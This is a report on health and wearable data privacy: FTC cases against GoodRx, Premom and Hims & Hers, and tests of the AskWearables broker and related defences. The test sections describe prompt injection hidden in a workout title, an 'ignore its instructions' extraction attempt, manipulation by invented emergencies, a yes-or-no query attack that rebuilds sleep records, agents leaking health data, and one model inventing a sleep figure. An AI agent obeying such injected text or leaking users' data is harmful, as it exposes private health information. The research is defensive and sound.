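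In 2019 GoodRx also compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as drugs for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook. Facebook matched these to its users' profiles, and GoodRx then showed those users health-related ads. Being on a list revealed what a person was taking, even if the list contained no medical details.

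The FTC treated GoodRx's sharing of health data for advertising as a breach that the company had failed to report under the Health Breach Notification Rule. In February 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It also had to ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and to get users' consent before sharing health data for other purposes. GoodRx did not admit wrongdoing.

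Easy Healthcare, which makes the ovulation-prediction app Premom, had promised not to share health data without users' knowledge or consent. According to the FTC, it sent events about users' fertility and pregnancies to Google and to AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company. SDKs in the app also sent precise location data and device identifiers to two analytics companies in China, Umeng and Jiguang. In a May 2023 settlement, Easy Healthcare agreed to pay $100,000 under the Health Breach Notification Rule and another $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. It also accepted a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising.

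The fines were small, but the orders limited what the companies could do with data. Without the ban in its order, GoodRx could have resumed the advertising after adding a sentence to its privacy policy, even if its fine had been larger.

### The case against Hims & Hers

Hims & Hers sells prescription treatments online for conditions such as hair loss, erectile dysfunction, anxiety and obesity. In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco over privacy and over subscriptions that customers say they didn't agree to and struggled to cancel. The company denies the allegations, and the court has not ruled on any of them.

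The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Hims described its process as "100% online, private, and secure" and led customers to believe that only medical providers would see their health information. It alleges that Hims gave this information to advertising companies by uploading customer lists to Meta and Snap, which could match them to people's accounts, and by putting tracking tools on its websites, including pixels from Google, Microsoft, Pinterest, Reddit, TikTok and X.

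Meta's Conversions API can connect a company's server directly to Meta's systems. Data sent this way may never pass through a customer's browser, so a researcher who tests only the website could miss it.

On 10 November, Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the suit against Hims & Hers. According to the amended complaint, Hims uploaded some 14 million customers' email addresses to Meta, and its trackers recorded about 8 million events that related to medical treatments (Rijo, *Hims & Hers faces seven states*, 2026). The plaintiffs now bring 16 counts, and Florida can seek up to $50,000 per violation. Utah wants the company to repay customers and give up its profits from the alleged practices (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent*, 2026).

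Hims says its privacy policy disclosed that it might share client information with advertisers. In October it asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 7 January 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026). The amended complaint, filed later, may change that schedule.

Before it settled, Flo similarly argued in its trial brief that every version of its privacy policy allowed the practices its users were suing over, according to Tom's Guide's *Jury finds Meta illegally collected data from women's health app Flo*. This defence is weaker when a company's advertising prominently promises privacy, because customers see the advertising first and most never read the policy.

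In its case against Hims, the FTC relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. The act requires companies to disclose the important terms before they take a customer's payment details, and the FTC argues that sharing health data with advertisers was one of those terms. The FTC did not accuse Hims of violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. It may doubt that the rule covers online medical forms, or it may want to keep the rule narrow, as its chairman's 2024 dissent would suggest.

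If the court accepts this theory, it could apply well beyond Hims, because Oura, Whoop, and many coaching apps and AI companies also sell memberships. Violating the subscription law counts as violating an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek money for customers, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone.

### Why fitness services seldom pay penalties

In 2014, FTC staff tested 12 health and fitness apps and found that they sent data to 76 outside companies. But documented privacy penalties against fitness and wearable services are rare, and the clearest American example concerns children.

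Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW (formerly Weight Watchers), recorded children's weight, food and physical activity. The FTC alleged that WW collected this data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents and getting parental consent, which violates a federal children's privacy law. In 2022, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms built from it. The FTC didn't need to prove that WW had broken a promise, because the law requires parental consent whatever a company tells its users.

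European regulators and campaigners have looked at fitness services more often, but usually without fines resulting. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in 2016 that the running app Runkeeper tracked people's location when they weren't using it. Runkeeper blamed a bug in its Android app involving an outside advertising service, and removed the service. Nike changed its running app after the Dutch investigation described in the previous section. However, Finland's data protection authority fined one company €122,000 for processing users' body mass index and maximal oxygen uptake without proper consent.

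In August 2023, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Fitbit in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb, new users must agree to let Fitbit send their data outside the EU, and they can withdraw that consent only by deleting their account, which also deletes their workout history. If noyb has described the process correctly, the complaint is strong, because withdrawing consent is much harder than giving it. A fine could reach 4% of the worldwide annual turnover of Google's parent company. The complaints are accusations, and they concern data transfers outside the EU rather than secret sharing with advertisers.

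The European Commission obtained commitments on wearable data through a merger review, without alleging a breach of privacy law. When the Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020, Google promised that for ten years it would not use European users' health and wellness data from Fitbit and other wrist-worn devices for its ads. It also promised to keep giving outside apps free access to Fitbit data through an API, with the user's consent, which helps anyone in Europe who wants to connect a Fitbit to an agent by an official route.

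Fines are probably rare for several reasons. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act rarely allows them and gives the FTC little basis for acting against a company that makes few promises. The FTC also did not enforce its Health Breach Notification Rule until 2023. The harm from a leaked list of people taking heart medicine is also easier to explain to a judge than the harm from leaked step counts, even though Google's SensorFM could estimate from wearable data whether someone had diabetes or depression.

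Violations are also hard to detect. The Flo case began with a newspaper's tests, and the users' lawyers needed an expert to analyze the app. In Europe, complaints about a large company often pass between national regulators, and companies can end the matter by changing their apps, as Runkeeper and Nike did.

European regulators have fined companies for hidden sharing of more obviously medical data. In 2024, Sweden's data protection authority fined two pharmacy chains, Apoteket and Apohem, 37 million and 8 million kronor respectively for sending customers' data to Meta through a tracking pixel.

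Washington's law has led to little action so far. In the first suit under it, filed in February 2025, Cassaundra Maxwell accused Amazon of collecting people's location through an advertising SDK inside other companies' apps, including the marketplace OfferUp. She argued that this data could reveal visits to health services. The suit doesn't involve a watch or a fitness app.

| Case | Data | Route | Promise broken | Legal theory | Result |
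|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Flo, 2021 | Periods and pregnancy | SDK events to Meta, Google and others | Keep health data private | Deception under Section 5 | Consent and privacy review, no fine |
| Flo's users against Meta, 2025 | The same | SDK events to Meta | Flo's promise, not Meta's | California's wiretapping law | Verdict for the users, damages in dispute |
| Flo's users against Google, Flo and Flurry | The same | SDK events | Flo's promise | Wiretapping for Google and Flurry; contract and privacy claims for Flo | $59.5 million in settlements |
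| GoodRx, 2023 | Medicines and conditions | SDKs, pixels and customer lists | Never share health data with advertisers | Health Breach Notification Rule and Section 5 | $1.5 million and an advertising ban |
| Premom, 2023 | Fertility, pregnancy and location | SDKs | No sharing without consent | Health Breach Notification Rule and Section 5 | $200,000 in total and an advertising ban |
| Hims & Hers, 2026 | Conditions and treatments | Customer lists and pixels | Private, seen only by medical providers | Section 5, subscription law and state laws | Pending and unproved |
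| Kurbo, 2022 | Children's weight, food and activity | Direct collection by the app | None needed | Children's privacy law | $1.5 million, with data and algorithms destroyed |
| noyb and Fitbit, 2023 | Users' Fitbit data | Transfers outside the EU | None needed | Invalid consent under the GDPR | Complaints |
| Maxwell against Amazon, 2025 | Location | SDK | None needed | Washington's health data law and others | Unproved allegations |

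### What carries over to AI agents

A Flo user who said she wanted to get pregnant had no idea that Meta was receiving her answer. Someone who connects an Oura ring to Claude knows that Anthropic will receive sleep data, because Claude can't answer questions about it otherwise. If the connector fetches last night's sleep and Claude comments on it, the user has no grounds for complaint based on cases like Flo's. Those cases also don't help much when a connector fetches too much data, because the user still knows who receives it.

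The comparison becomes close when a company the user doesn't know about receives the data. Suppose the developer of a hosted connector adds an analytics SDK to find out which tools people use. An agent's tool call has a name and a value, as Flo's events did. Flo sent `R_CHOOSE_GOAL` with the value `GOAL:GET_PREGNANT`, and the connector might send `menstrual_cycle` with the value `days: 90` and an account identifier. The SDK's maker would then know that this person had asked an agent about her last three cycles, even if it never received the records.

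The developer might add the SDK innocently, as many app makers do. Egelman called using SDKs good engineering practice, provided developers check what the code does. Crash reports pose a similar risk. If a tool fails halfway through a request, the error report may include the data it was processing, such as a month of heart rates.

The maker of the analytics SDK couldn't rely entirely on terms that forbid developers to send health data, because the jury found against Meta even though it had such terms. A small company that received a few sleep records through a developer's mistake would resemble the birdwatcher. It would start to resemble Meta if its staff noticed that a client called "Garmin Sleep Coach" was sending heart rates every day and they kept the data.

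A connector operator who promises to pass data only to Claude, then sells a list of users with poor sleep to a mattress company, would be an even clearer case, much like GoodRx. Selling access to tokens would be worse, because the buyer could keep fetching new data. An operator running a business could face an FTC deception case, and the Health Breach Notification Rule would probably apply as well.

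Undisclosed reuse by the AI company is harder to judge. Users chose to share their data with the company, so they couldn't easily call it an eavesdropper, but they didn't necessarily agree to every use. If a company promised not to train on health conversations and secretly did so, the FTC could bring a deception case like the one against Flo. The case would be weaker if the company announced the change, as OpenAI did in November.

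Donato's approach to consent would also make vague terms risky, at least in California wiretapping cases. If "how you use their services" didn't cover survey answers, then "we use content to improve our services" might not cover giving an outside company a user's conversations about their heart rate. It would be much safer to tell users clearly, when they connect a service, "We will send your questions and our answers to these three companies, for these reasons."

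Donato's ruling also suggests that an agent's answers deserve the same protection as the user's questions. He treated the cycle day as part of the confidential exchange even though Flo's app had calculated it. An agent's remark that a user's temperature pattern looks like early pregnancy reveals more than a cycle day does. An outside company that secretly recorded only the agent's side of the chat could still be liable.

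None of these cases covers the leakage that researchers measure in agents' messages, which is unplanned and earns nobody a profit. A regulator could act more easily if a company had advertised that its agent never shares health data without permission, because the tests described earlier would be evidence against that statement. A company that knew its agent often leaked and kept quiet could also face a legal claim for hiding something important, though that argument is untested.

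Some connectors' marketing already comes close to the kind of promise the FTC acts on. If a paid service told customers their data "never leaves your machine" while the agent sent every record to an AI company, it would be making a false statement about what its customers care about. Users of the free projects described earlier have at least chosen the AI company, and the FTC would have little reason to pursue a hobbyist who gave software away.

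Proving any of this would often be harder than in Flo's case. Meta's SDK ran on the user's phone, where Egelman could examine it and capture what it sent. A hosted connector runs on a computer that only its operator controls. If the connector copied sleep records to a data broker, the transfer would go from one server to another and leave no trace on the user's phone or watch. An investigator would need a whistleblower, a demand for documents or a mistake by the operator. In the Hims investigation, the FTC demanded documents in October 2023, almost three years before it sued.

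Remedies would also be harder to design for AI companies. GoodRx could ask Facebook to delete a customer list, but an AI company can't simply remove one person's sleep records from a model already trained on them. The Kurbo settlement offers a precedent, since WW had to destroy algorithms built from data it shouldn't have had. But those algorithms ran a small program that recommends diets. Ordering a company to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because some of its training data came from health chats, would be much more drastic, and a court might well settle for a fine and a ban on further use.

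## Can software between the data and the agent limit what the agent sees?

A broker is software between the data and the agent that computes the answer to each question and releases only what the user's policy allows. If someone asks how they slept last night, the agent receives an answer about last night but not the other six weeks of records. A broker can therefore limit what is shared before any data is released, whereas regulators acted against Flo and GoodRx after advertising companies had received the data.

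Sports Vision AI, a Minnesota company, has built a broker of this kind called AskWearables. Kodathala and colleagues, who work there, tested it in November 2026. The broker made weaker models much more accurate and almost eliminated their leaks. The strongest models gained much less, and two of the three did clearly worse with the broker on an outside benchmark.

### Following a question through the broker

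Suppose someone asks their agent on 25 November how many steps they took over the last seven days, ending yesterday. The agent has one tool, which sends the question to the broker in plain language. There a second language model, the planner, turns it into a query in a fixed format. The planner knows the date, the user's time zone, 15 kinds of measurement and eight operations, such as a total or a trend. It has no access to the user's records. For this question it writes:

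```json
{"operation": "aggregate", "params": {"statistic": "total"},
 "metrics": ["steps"],
 "window": {"start": "2026-11-18", "end": "2026-11-24"}}
```

The policy gate then compares the query with the grant, which is the permission the user gave this agent. A grant specifies which measurements the agent may see, a maximum period, a maximum level of detail and one of five purposes, such as scheduling or sleep coaching. The gate refuses measurements outside the grant and shortens periods that are too long. An agent can get blood glucose, cycle tracking, ECG or sleep apnoea data only if the grant names that type of data. The gate also blocks data from any company whose terms forbid AI use, as Strava's do.

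The gate is ordinary code and uses only the purpose in the grant, so an agent can't change the result by wording its request cleverly or claiming a new purpose.

After the gate approves the query, tested code reads the records and does the arithmetic. If a phone and a watch both counted steps on the same day, the code uses only one of the counts. Language models often fail to do this. Given the full record, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b added the two devices' counts together and reported 11,405 steps for a day when the person had taken 7,409.

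In the seven-day example, the person has no data for 18, 19 and 20 November. The code adds up the other four days and gets 29,680 steps, an average of 7,420 a day. It returns a short reply, called a packet, with this total, the four daily counts and a warning that the true total is unknown because three days are missing. If the person averaged the same on the missing days, the total would be about 51,900.

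The correct answer is therefore "unknown". Mistral Small 3.1 gave that answer when it received the packet. When it had the whole record, it misaligned the dates and reported 35,677 steps. Llama 3.3 70B received the same packet but ignored the warning and reported 29,680 steps. In most of the remaining errors in the main test, the packet was also sound but the model misread it.

The broker also writes a receipt for every release and refusal, recording the agent, the purpose, the data requested and the reason for the decision. Each receipt is mathematically linked to the one before, so an outsider who alters an old receipt breaks the chain. The company running the broker could still rewrite the whole chain, because it keeps the receipts on its own platform.

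### Four release levels

The gate also decides how much detail to release. The sleep examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, flag | Whether a condition was met | Slept under six hours at least once this week: yes |
| 1, bucket | A rough comparison with the user's own baseline | Last night: moderately below usual |
| 2, values | Numbers, including daily ones | Last night: 5 h 30 min |
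| 3, raw | Individual samples and session details, including workout titles and notes | Every recorded stage of the night |

To choose a bucket, the code takes the last 28 valid days from the same device and finds the range that holds the middle half of the values. Anything inside that range counts as usual. A value up to half the range's width below it is "slightly" below usual, and one up to one and a half widths below it is "moderately" below. Suppose the middle half of someone's nights runs from 6 h 30 min to 7 h 30 min, a range of 60 minutes. A night of 5 h 30 min is 60 minutes below the range, or one full width, so it is moderately below usual. The agent learns that the user slept moderately less than usual, but not how long they slept.

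Each operation has a least detailed level of data that can answer it, such as a bucket for a trend or values for a total. The gate releases data at that level. If the grant allows only a coarser level, the gate releases the coarser version instead of refusing. For example, a scheduling assistant whose grant stops at buckets can ask for last night's sleep and learn only that it was below usual. Kodathala and colleagues chose this design because a refusal would push agents to keep rephrasing the question.

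The principle comes from HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, but the levels only approximate a minimum. The packet in the step example contained four daily counts, although the user had asked for one total.

### The main test

Kodathala and colleagues invented ten people, each with 45 days of data, and wrote ten questions about each person. Most of the records contained a problem found in real ones, such as missing days, a change of watch or a flight across time zones. Because the researchers had invented the data, they knew the right answer to every question.

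Nine models answered the 100 questions. Three were among the strongest available: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model worked in three ways:

- **Raw context:** the model had the person's whole 45-day export in front of it.
- **Open tools:** the model could fetch any measurement for any dates, as with many of today's connectors.
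- **Broker:** the model could only send questions to AskWearables.

| | Raw context | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Health data reaching the model per question (median characters) | 11,630 | 666 | 934 |
| Privacy runs with a leak, all models | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% (1 of 300) |
| Privacy runs with a leak, three strongest models | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

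The accuracy gain was largest for weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B went from 63% with raw context to 98% with the broker. Claude Fable 5.2 went from 98% to 100%, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions.

The broker's average gain of 14 points over raw context is also somewhat overstated. In 37 raw-context runs, the model reached its output limit before giving an answer, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Excluding them reduces the gain to 11 points. It falls to 7 if we also exclude a question about heart rate variability, for which the scoring rule matched the broker's own definition of a trend.

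With raw context, which exported 45 days of data for every question, the model received about 12.5 times as much health data as it did with the broker. The ratio would be much smaller for a connector that exported only one week. Open tools delivered less data than the broker, because models usually fetched one measurement for a few days. The broker's advantage over open tools is that it limits what the agent can fetch. An agent with open tools can request the rest of the 45 days at any time, whether by mistake or because of prompt injection.

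### Where the leaks came from

The privacy test used four situations that tempted agents to reveal too much:

| Situation | Raw context | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workout title contains a hidden instruction to add weight and heart rate to a summary for a coach | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone tells a scheduling assistant to ignore its instructions and hand over weight and heart rate | 25% | 8% | 0% |
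| A user asks a sleep coach about their own weight and heart rate before a doctor's visit | 81% | 52% | 0% |
| A user asks an assistant to use their sleep data to explain to their manager why a meeting must move | 41% | 35% | 1% |

The gap between the broker and the other two methods came from the open-weight models, which leaked in 68% of their runs with raw context and 29% with open tools. None of the three strongest models leaked in more than one of its 20 runs under any method. This doesn't prove that they are safe without a broker. A model that leaks 10% of the time has about a one in eight chance of completing 20 runs without a leak, and strong models leaked far more often in the harder AgentCIScope tests.

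Many of the leaks are also debatable. Of the 71 leaks with open tools, 65 came from the last two situations, in which users asked the agent to use their own data. Someone who asks for their own weight before seeing a doctor probably wants to know it. The broker refused because the grant covered only sleep, and that refusal counted as a success in the test. A real user might find the refusal annoying and switch to an agent with fewer limits.

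Kodathala and colleagues also wrote the grants themselves, and every grant withheld all the figures that would count as a leak. The broker could therefore fail only if a model made up a figure. This happened once, when gpt-oss-20b reported to the manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours", although it had received no sleep figure. The test shows that the gate enforces strict grants, but not whether ordinary people would write them or tap "allow everything" instead.

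The researchers counted leaks with automatic rules. In a trial, one in three of the leaks they flagged was a false alarm. The researchers corrected the rules but didn't check the new version against new hand-labelled examples. Errors of that kind couldn't explain a gap between 55% and 0.3%, but they make the exact figures for the first two methods less certain.

### Results on an outside benchmark

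The same team designed the broker, the questions and the scoring, so a test by outsiders is valuable. The Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA) benchmark has 4,000 factual questions about four synthetic users. Kodathala and colleagues selected 120 that the broker's operations could answer and 60 that they couldn't.

On the 120 answerable questions, models got 50% right with the broker, 56% with raw context and 55% with open tools. Accuracy fell most for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 65% with raw context to 45% with the broker, and for gpt-oss-120b, from 65% to 46%. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 67% to 52%.

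On the other 60 questions, models with the broker responded 84% of the time that they couldn't answer, compared with 48% for the other methods. Some of these responses were unhelpful, because the raw record contained enough information to answer 26 of the 60, such as questions about medians, which the broker doesn't calculate. More than half of PHIA's 4,000 questions need operations that AskWearables leaves out.

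The researchers traced many of the wrong answers to two design choices. In 191 runs, the question asked how many nights met a condition, but the gate released only a yes or no because that was the lowest level for a threshold check. In another 108 runs, the question used "heart rate" to mean resting heart rate. The planner requested ordinary heart rate, which the grant excluded, so the agent received no data.

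Kodathala and colleagues then changed the broker to release counts when a question asked for them and, when it refused a request, to mention a similar measurement the grant did allow. On a fresh set of PHIA questions, six open-weight models scored 56% with the broker and 55% with raw context. But the new planner instructions reduced the number of correct week-to-week comparisons from 83 to 73 out of 90 runs. After a second change gave the planner the exact dates for both periods, 88 of 90 runs were correct.

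On the fresh questions, the final version of the broker and raw context both scored 55%. Against PHIA's official answers, the broker still scored lower, at 40% to raw context's 47%. Some of those answers use odd definitions, such as counting eight days as "the last 7 days" or time in bed as sleep, so the official score partly measures whether a system uses PHIA's definitions. With the questions taken as worded, gpt-oss-120b still scored only 52% with the final broker, against 70% with raw context. The researchers didn't run the three strongest models on the fresh questions, so it is unknown whether the changes helped GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

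The team also used real Fitbit data from 16 people in two public datasets. The final broker was right 88% of the time with the six open-weight models, up from 83% for the original version. That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team wrote the final planner instructions after seeing earlier results on the same questions.

### What the broker can't prevent

The planner is another model that reads the user's question, and the question itself can be sensitive. Someone who asks whether their temperature has stayed high since they stopped taking the pill reveals details of their reproductive health before the broker releases any data. Both the company hosting the planner and the company behind the agent receive that question.

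AskWearables also needs its own copy of the user's records to compute answers, and its design assumes the operator is trustworthy. If someone connected an Oura ring to Claude through a hosted broker, Anthropic would receive far less data, but one more company would hold all of the user's records.

Coarse answers can still reveal private facts. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a "slightly above usual" temperature may hint at an illness or a phase of the menstrual cycle. The gate blocks cycle tracking by name, but it doesn't check what else someone could infer from a permitted measurement.

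Many small answers can also add up to the full record. Suppose a grant allows only yes-or-no flags, and an agent asks whether the user slept under six hours on 3 November. If the answer is no, it asks about nine hours, then seven and a half, halving the possible range each time. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and 12 hours contain only 720 minutes. Ten questions are therefore enough to work out how long the user slept that night to the minute, and 450 questions cover 45 nights.

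AskWearables can limit the number of packets an agent receives per day. With a limit of 20, those 450 questions would take 23 days, but the study kept the limit off and did not test an attack of this kind. Ordinary use can also reveal a lot of data over time. Someone who asks for last night's sleep every morning for a year will have given the AI company 365 nights of data, one packet at a time.

### Sending answers instead of data

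The idea of keeping the data and sending only answers is older than AI agents. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes a store where a person keeps their own phone and sensor data. An app installs a small piece of code in the store, and that code reads only the data the user approved and sends back only a result. For example, a music app's code could use the person's current activity to choose a song, and the music company would receive the song's name but not the activity data.

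This is more flexible than AskWearables because each app can compute whatever it needs. But somebody has to check that code, since a dishonest developer could hide extra information in the answers. De Montjoye and colleagues listed automatic checking as an unsolved problem. They also warned that apps might ask too many questions or combine their answers with those of other apps, and that refusing a question can itself reveal information. AskWearables avoids that last problem because its daily limit depends on how many packets the agent has received, not on what the data contains.

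openPDS has been used with health data, in a month-long study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder or depression and a comparison group. Their phones recorded sleep behaviour, movement and social contact. Participants were generally comfortable sharing their data with doctors and less so with friends. The study showed that people would accept such a system, but it didn't measure how well the system resisted a dishonest app.

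### A second model that trims the data

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model instead of fixed rules to decide what an agent needs. Before the agent talks to anyone outside, a separate model reads the user's task and full profile and gives the agent only the relevant facts. An agent booking a restaurant table might get the user's name and allergies but not their medications. If the restaurant asks for something else, the agent has to go back to the user.

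Researchers attacked agents with invented emergencies, such as an alien invasion in which the user's age was needed to save the Earth. An ordinary agent running Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of private facts when the other party asked plainly, but only 45% under this kind of attack. With AirGapAgent, it withheld 97% in both cases, but it shared only 89% of the facts it was supposed to share, down from 99%.

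The trimming model never exchanges messages with the attacker, so the attacker can't manipulate it. It can still misjudge which data a task requires. Exercise hours were the fact in the test closest to wearable data, and the model shared them in 60% of the cases where the task didn't call for them. The model also needs a clear task description. When the description gave only a general area, such as "health", the share of private facts withheld fell from 97% to 69%.

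Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent on 20 invented profiles that included medications, mental health and disabilities, but not heart rate or sleep records. Kodathala and colleagues didn't compare their broker with it. Unlike that broker, which has only eight operations, AirGapAgent can handle tasks that nobody planned for. But its trimming model reads the full profile, so if the model runs on an AI company's computers, the company still receives all of it. AirGapAgent would reduce exposure, as opposed to leakage, only if the trimming model ran on the user's own device.

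### Permissions tied to a purpose

Phones usually ask for permission when an app is installed or when it first needs something. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explains why both methods work poorly for agents. At installation, nobody knows which data a future question will require, so the user has to allow too much. Asking each time would produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them. Rod Trent already advises users of his Garmin connector to skip the prompts by choosing "Always allow."

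*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning each request into a certificate that lasts only for that request and limits which tools the agent may use, even if the user has already approved others. If someone asks how they slept, the certificate could allow the sleep tool and block the one that sends email. The certificate doesn't guarantee that anyone who later receives the sleep data will use it for the same purpose.

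AskWearables instead ties the purpose to the grant, so an agent approved as a sleep coach keeps that purpose until the user changes the grant. This is harder to manipulate, but it led to the refusal before the doctor's visit. A certificate for each request could have allowed the weight question if the system had understood the request correctly. The AskWearables privacy runs, which used synthetic wearable records, tested grants tied to a purpose but not certificates that change with each request.

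### Models that run on the user's device

A model on the user's phone can read the record without sending it to an AI company. Three recent studies tested this on health data, all using models small enough for a phone.

*HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models on eight tasks based on data from Fitbits and other wearables, such as estimating stress, fatigue or calories burned. The small models did about as well as larger ones on most tasks, although the larger ones were mostly older models such as GPT-4. One of the small models answered in 1.8 seconds on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. On several tasks, however, some models gave the most common answer every time. A model that always rates stress as 3 out of 5 will have a small average error if most people report 3, even though it hasn't learned anything from the data.

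*On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on estimating people's stress on a five-point scale. The best had an average error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.50 for conventional programs trained on the same kind of data. The smallest model responded in under half a second. All three made smaller errors when given averages and ranges instead of daily readings. This supports the broker's approach of doing the arithmetic in code, even when the data never leaves the phone.

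In *PocketTSLM*, Rosenblattl, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) ran a model on an iPhone. The model reads the signal directly instead of a written list of numbers. Writing out four readings as text takes up 12 times as much of the model's limited context as this method, and longer recordings written as text exceeded the phone's capacity. The model identified the sleep stage correctly in 17 of 20 recordings. With so few recordings, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. The app sent no data anywhere while it worked. The recordings were of brain waves, which ordinary watches don't collect, though the app can also read an ECG from an Apple Watch.

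These studies tested whether small models can interpret health data, and none tested an agent that also searches a calendar or writes emails. Running such an agent on the phone would reduce exposure, but the agent could still leak heart rate data in a message. In the AskWearables tests, gpt-oss-20b, the kind of model a person might run on a good home computer, leaked in 32 of 40 runs with the raw record and in one of 40 with the broker. A smaller model on a phone might leak at least as often, so keeping the data away from AI companies doesn't remove the need to limit what the agent receives.

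## Which way of connecting an agent protects the data best?

For a single question to a cloud model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the safest method is to export a file, delete everything irrelevant to the question and upload the rest. For regular questions, someone who can run a script is best off using the device maker's official key with software on their own computer. Most other people are better off with an AI company's own health feature than with a stranger's server. A model that runs on the user's own device protects the data better than any of these, but it can do less.

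This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tested all these methods against each other. Kodathala and colleagues came closest, but they didn't study stolen passwords or forgotten copies of data, which several of the comparisons below depend on.

### The options side by side

The device maker keeps a copy of the data whichever method the user picks, so the first table omits that copy. The aggregator row also covers other hosted services that the maker has approved, such as Fitness AI Connector.

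| Method | Who holds the password or token | What reaches the model | Who else gets a copy | How to end access and delete copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Nobody | Everything in the file | The AI company | Nothing to revoke; delete the file and the chat |
| Unofficial connector on the user's computer | The user's computer, which also handles the password | Whatever the agent fetches | The AI company | Delete the token, any local database and the chats |
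| Hosted unofficial connector | The operator, who also receives the password | Whatever the agent fetches | The AI company, and the operator if it stores records | Use the operator's disconnect page, change the password, delete the chats |
| Maker's official key with local software | The user's computer | Whatever the software lets the agent fetch | The AI company | Cancel the key with the maker, delete local files and chats |
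| AI company's health feature | The AI company has access to the allowed categories but no password | Any allowed category | The AI company, plus a go-between for medical records | Disconnect, then delete chats and memories |
| Aggregator or approved hosted service | That company | Whatever the agent or app requests | That company, any app it serves and the AI company | Withdraw permission with the maker, then ask each company to delete |
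| Hosted broker | The broker's operator | A computed answer | The operator has the full record, the AI company has the answers | End the agent's grant, ask the operator to delete, delete the chats |
| Model on the user's device | The device | Possibly everything, but it stays on the device | Nobody | Delete the app and its data |

HIPAA generally covers none of these methods. The second table therefore shows who might have to answer for a failure under other US laws.

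| Method | Who might have to answer for a failure | Do the maker's terms allow it? | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | The AI company if it breaks a promise; the breach rule is doubtful | Yes, where the maker offers exports | Fresh data, and time spent trimming |
| Unofficial connector on the user's computer | The AI company; the author of free software probably owes nothing | No approval | Reliability |
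| Hosted unofficial connector | Probably the operator, under the breach rule | No approval | Reliability |
| Maker's official key with local software | The AI company, and the maker for its own failures | Garmin offers a key for personal use; Strava bans AI use of its API data | Easy setup and some of the maker's scores |
| AI company's health feature | Probably the AI company, under the breach rule and its own promises | Yes, through the phone's health store | Some of the maker's scores; not available in Europe |
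| Aggregator or approved hosted service | Each company, with duties that depend on its role | Only with the maker's approval | Little |
| Hosted broker | Probably the operator, under the breach rule | Only with the maker's approval | Answers the broker can't compute |
| Model on the user's device | The maker, since no other company has the data | Depends on how the data reaches the device | The strongest models |

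In most of these cases, the FTC or a state would sue, and the user would at best get a notice. The GDPR covers every company that serves people in Europe, and users there can claim compensation themselves.

### The close calls

Uploading a file trimmed to one week of sleep data gives the AI company only that week and no way to fetch more. The company's built-in health feature keeps syncing, and ChatGPT can use the synced data in any conversation. But OpenAI's stricter terms for connected data don't cover uploaded files, so users have to turn off model training to keep a file from being used for it. A user who forgets to trim the file may also share more than the feature would have fetched. The file is better for an occasional question, but the built-in feature is more realistic for daily use because few people will trim a file every morning.

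A local unofficial connector protects data better than a hosted one if the user installs a version that other people have reviewed and runs it in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations that process private data to always prefer a local MCP server. However, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious local server can read files that have nothing to do with fitness.

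Tokens can also keep working after someone tries a connector and forgets about it. Trent's hosted service renews each Garmin token at every request, so a session can stay active indefinitely. One local Garmin connector listed on Glama saves a token that lasts about a year.

An official sign-in keeps the user's password away from a hosted service's operator, but the operator may still keep the user's records. FMP, a one-person business in Japan, runs Fitness AI Connector, which uses Garmin's official API. Under FMP's *Terms of Service* (2026), it can keep paying subscribers' synced data for up to ten years. Except in cases of injury or death, the terms limit what a paying customer can claim for ordinary negligence to the last 12 months' fees, which is $36 on the $3 monthly plan.

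Glama's *Garmin MCP Gateway* describes MissingMCP, a hosted service that shows an operator can do better. To connect to Garmin, MissingMCP asks for the user's password but keeps only the resulting tokens. To connect a Whoop fitness band, users sign in on Whoop's own page. MissingMCP gets read-only access and stores no Whoop records. If a user cancels access at Whoop, MissingMCP detects this the next time it tries to renew the token, then deletes its tokens for that user.

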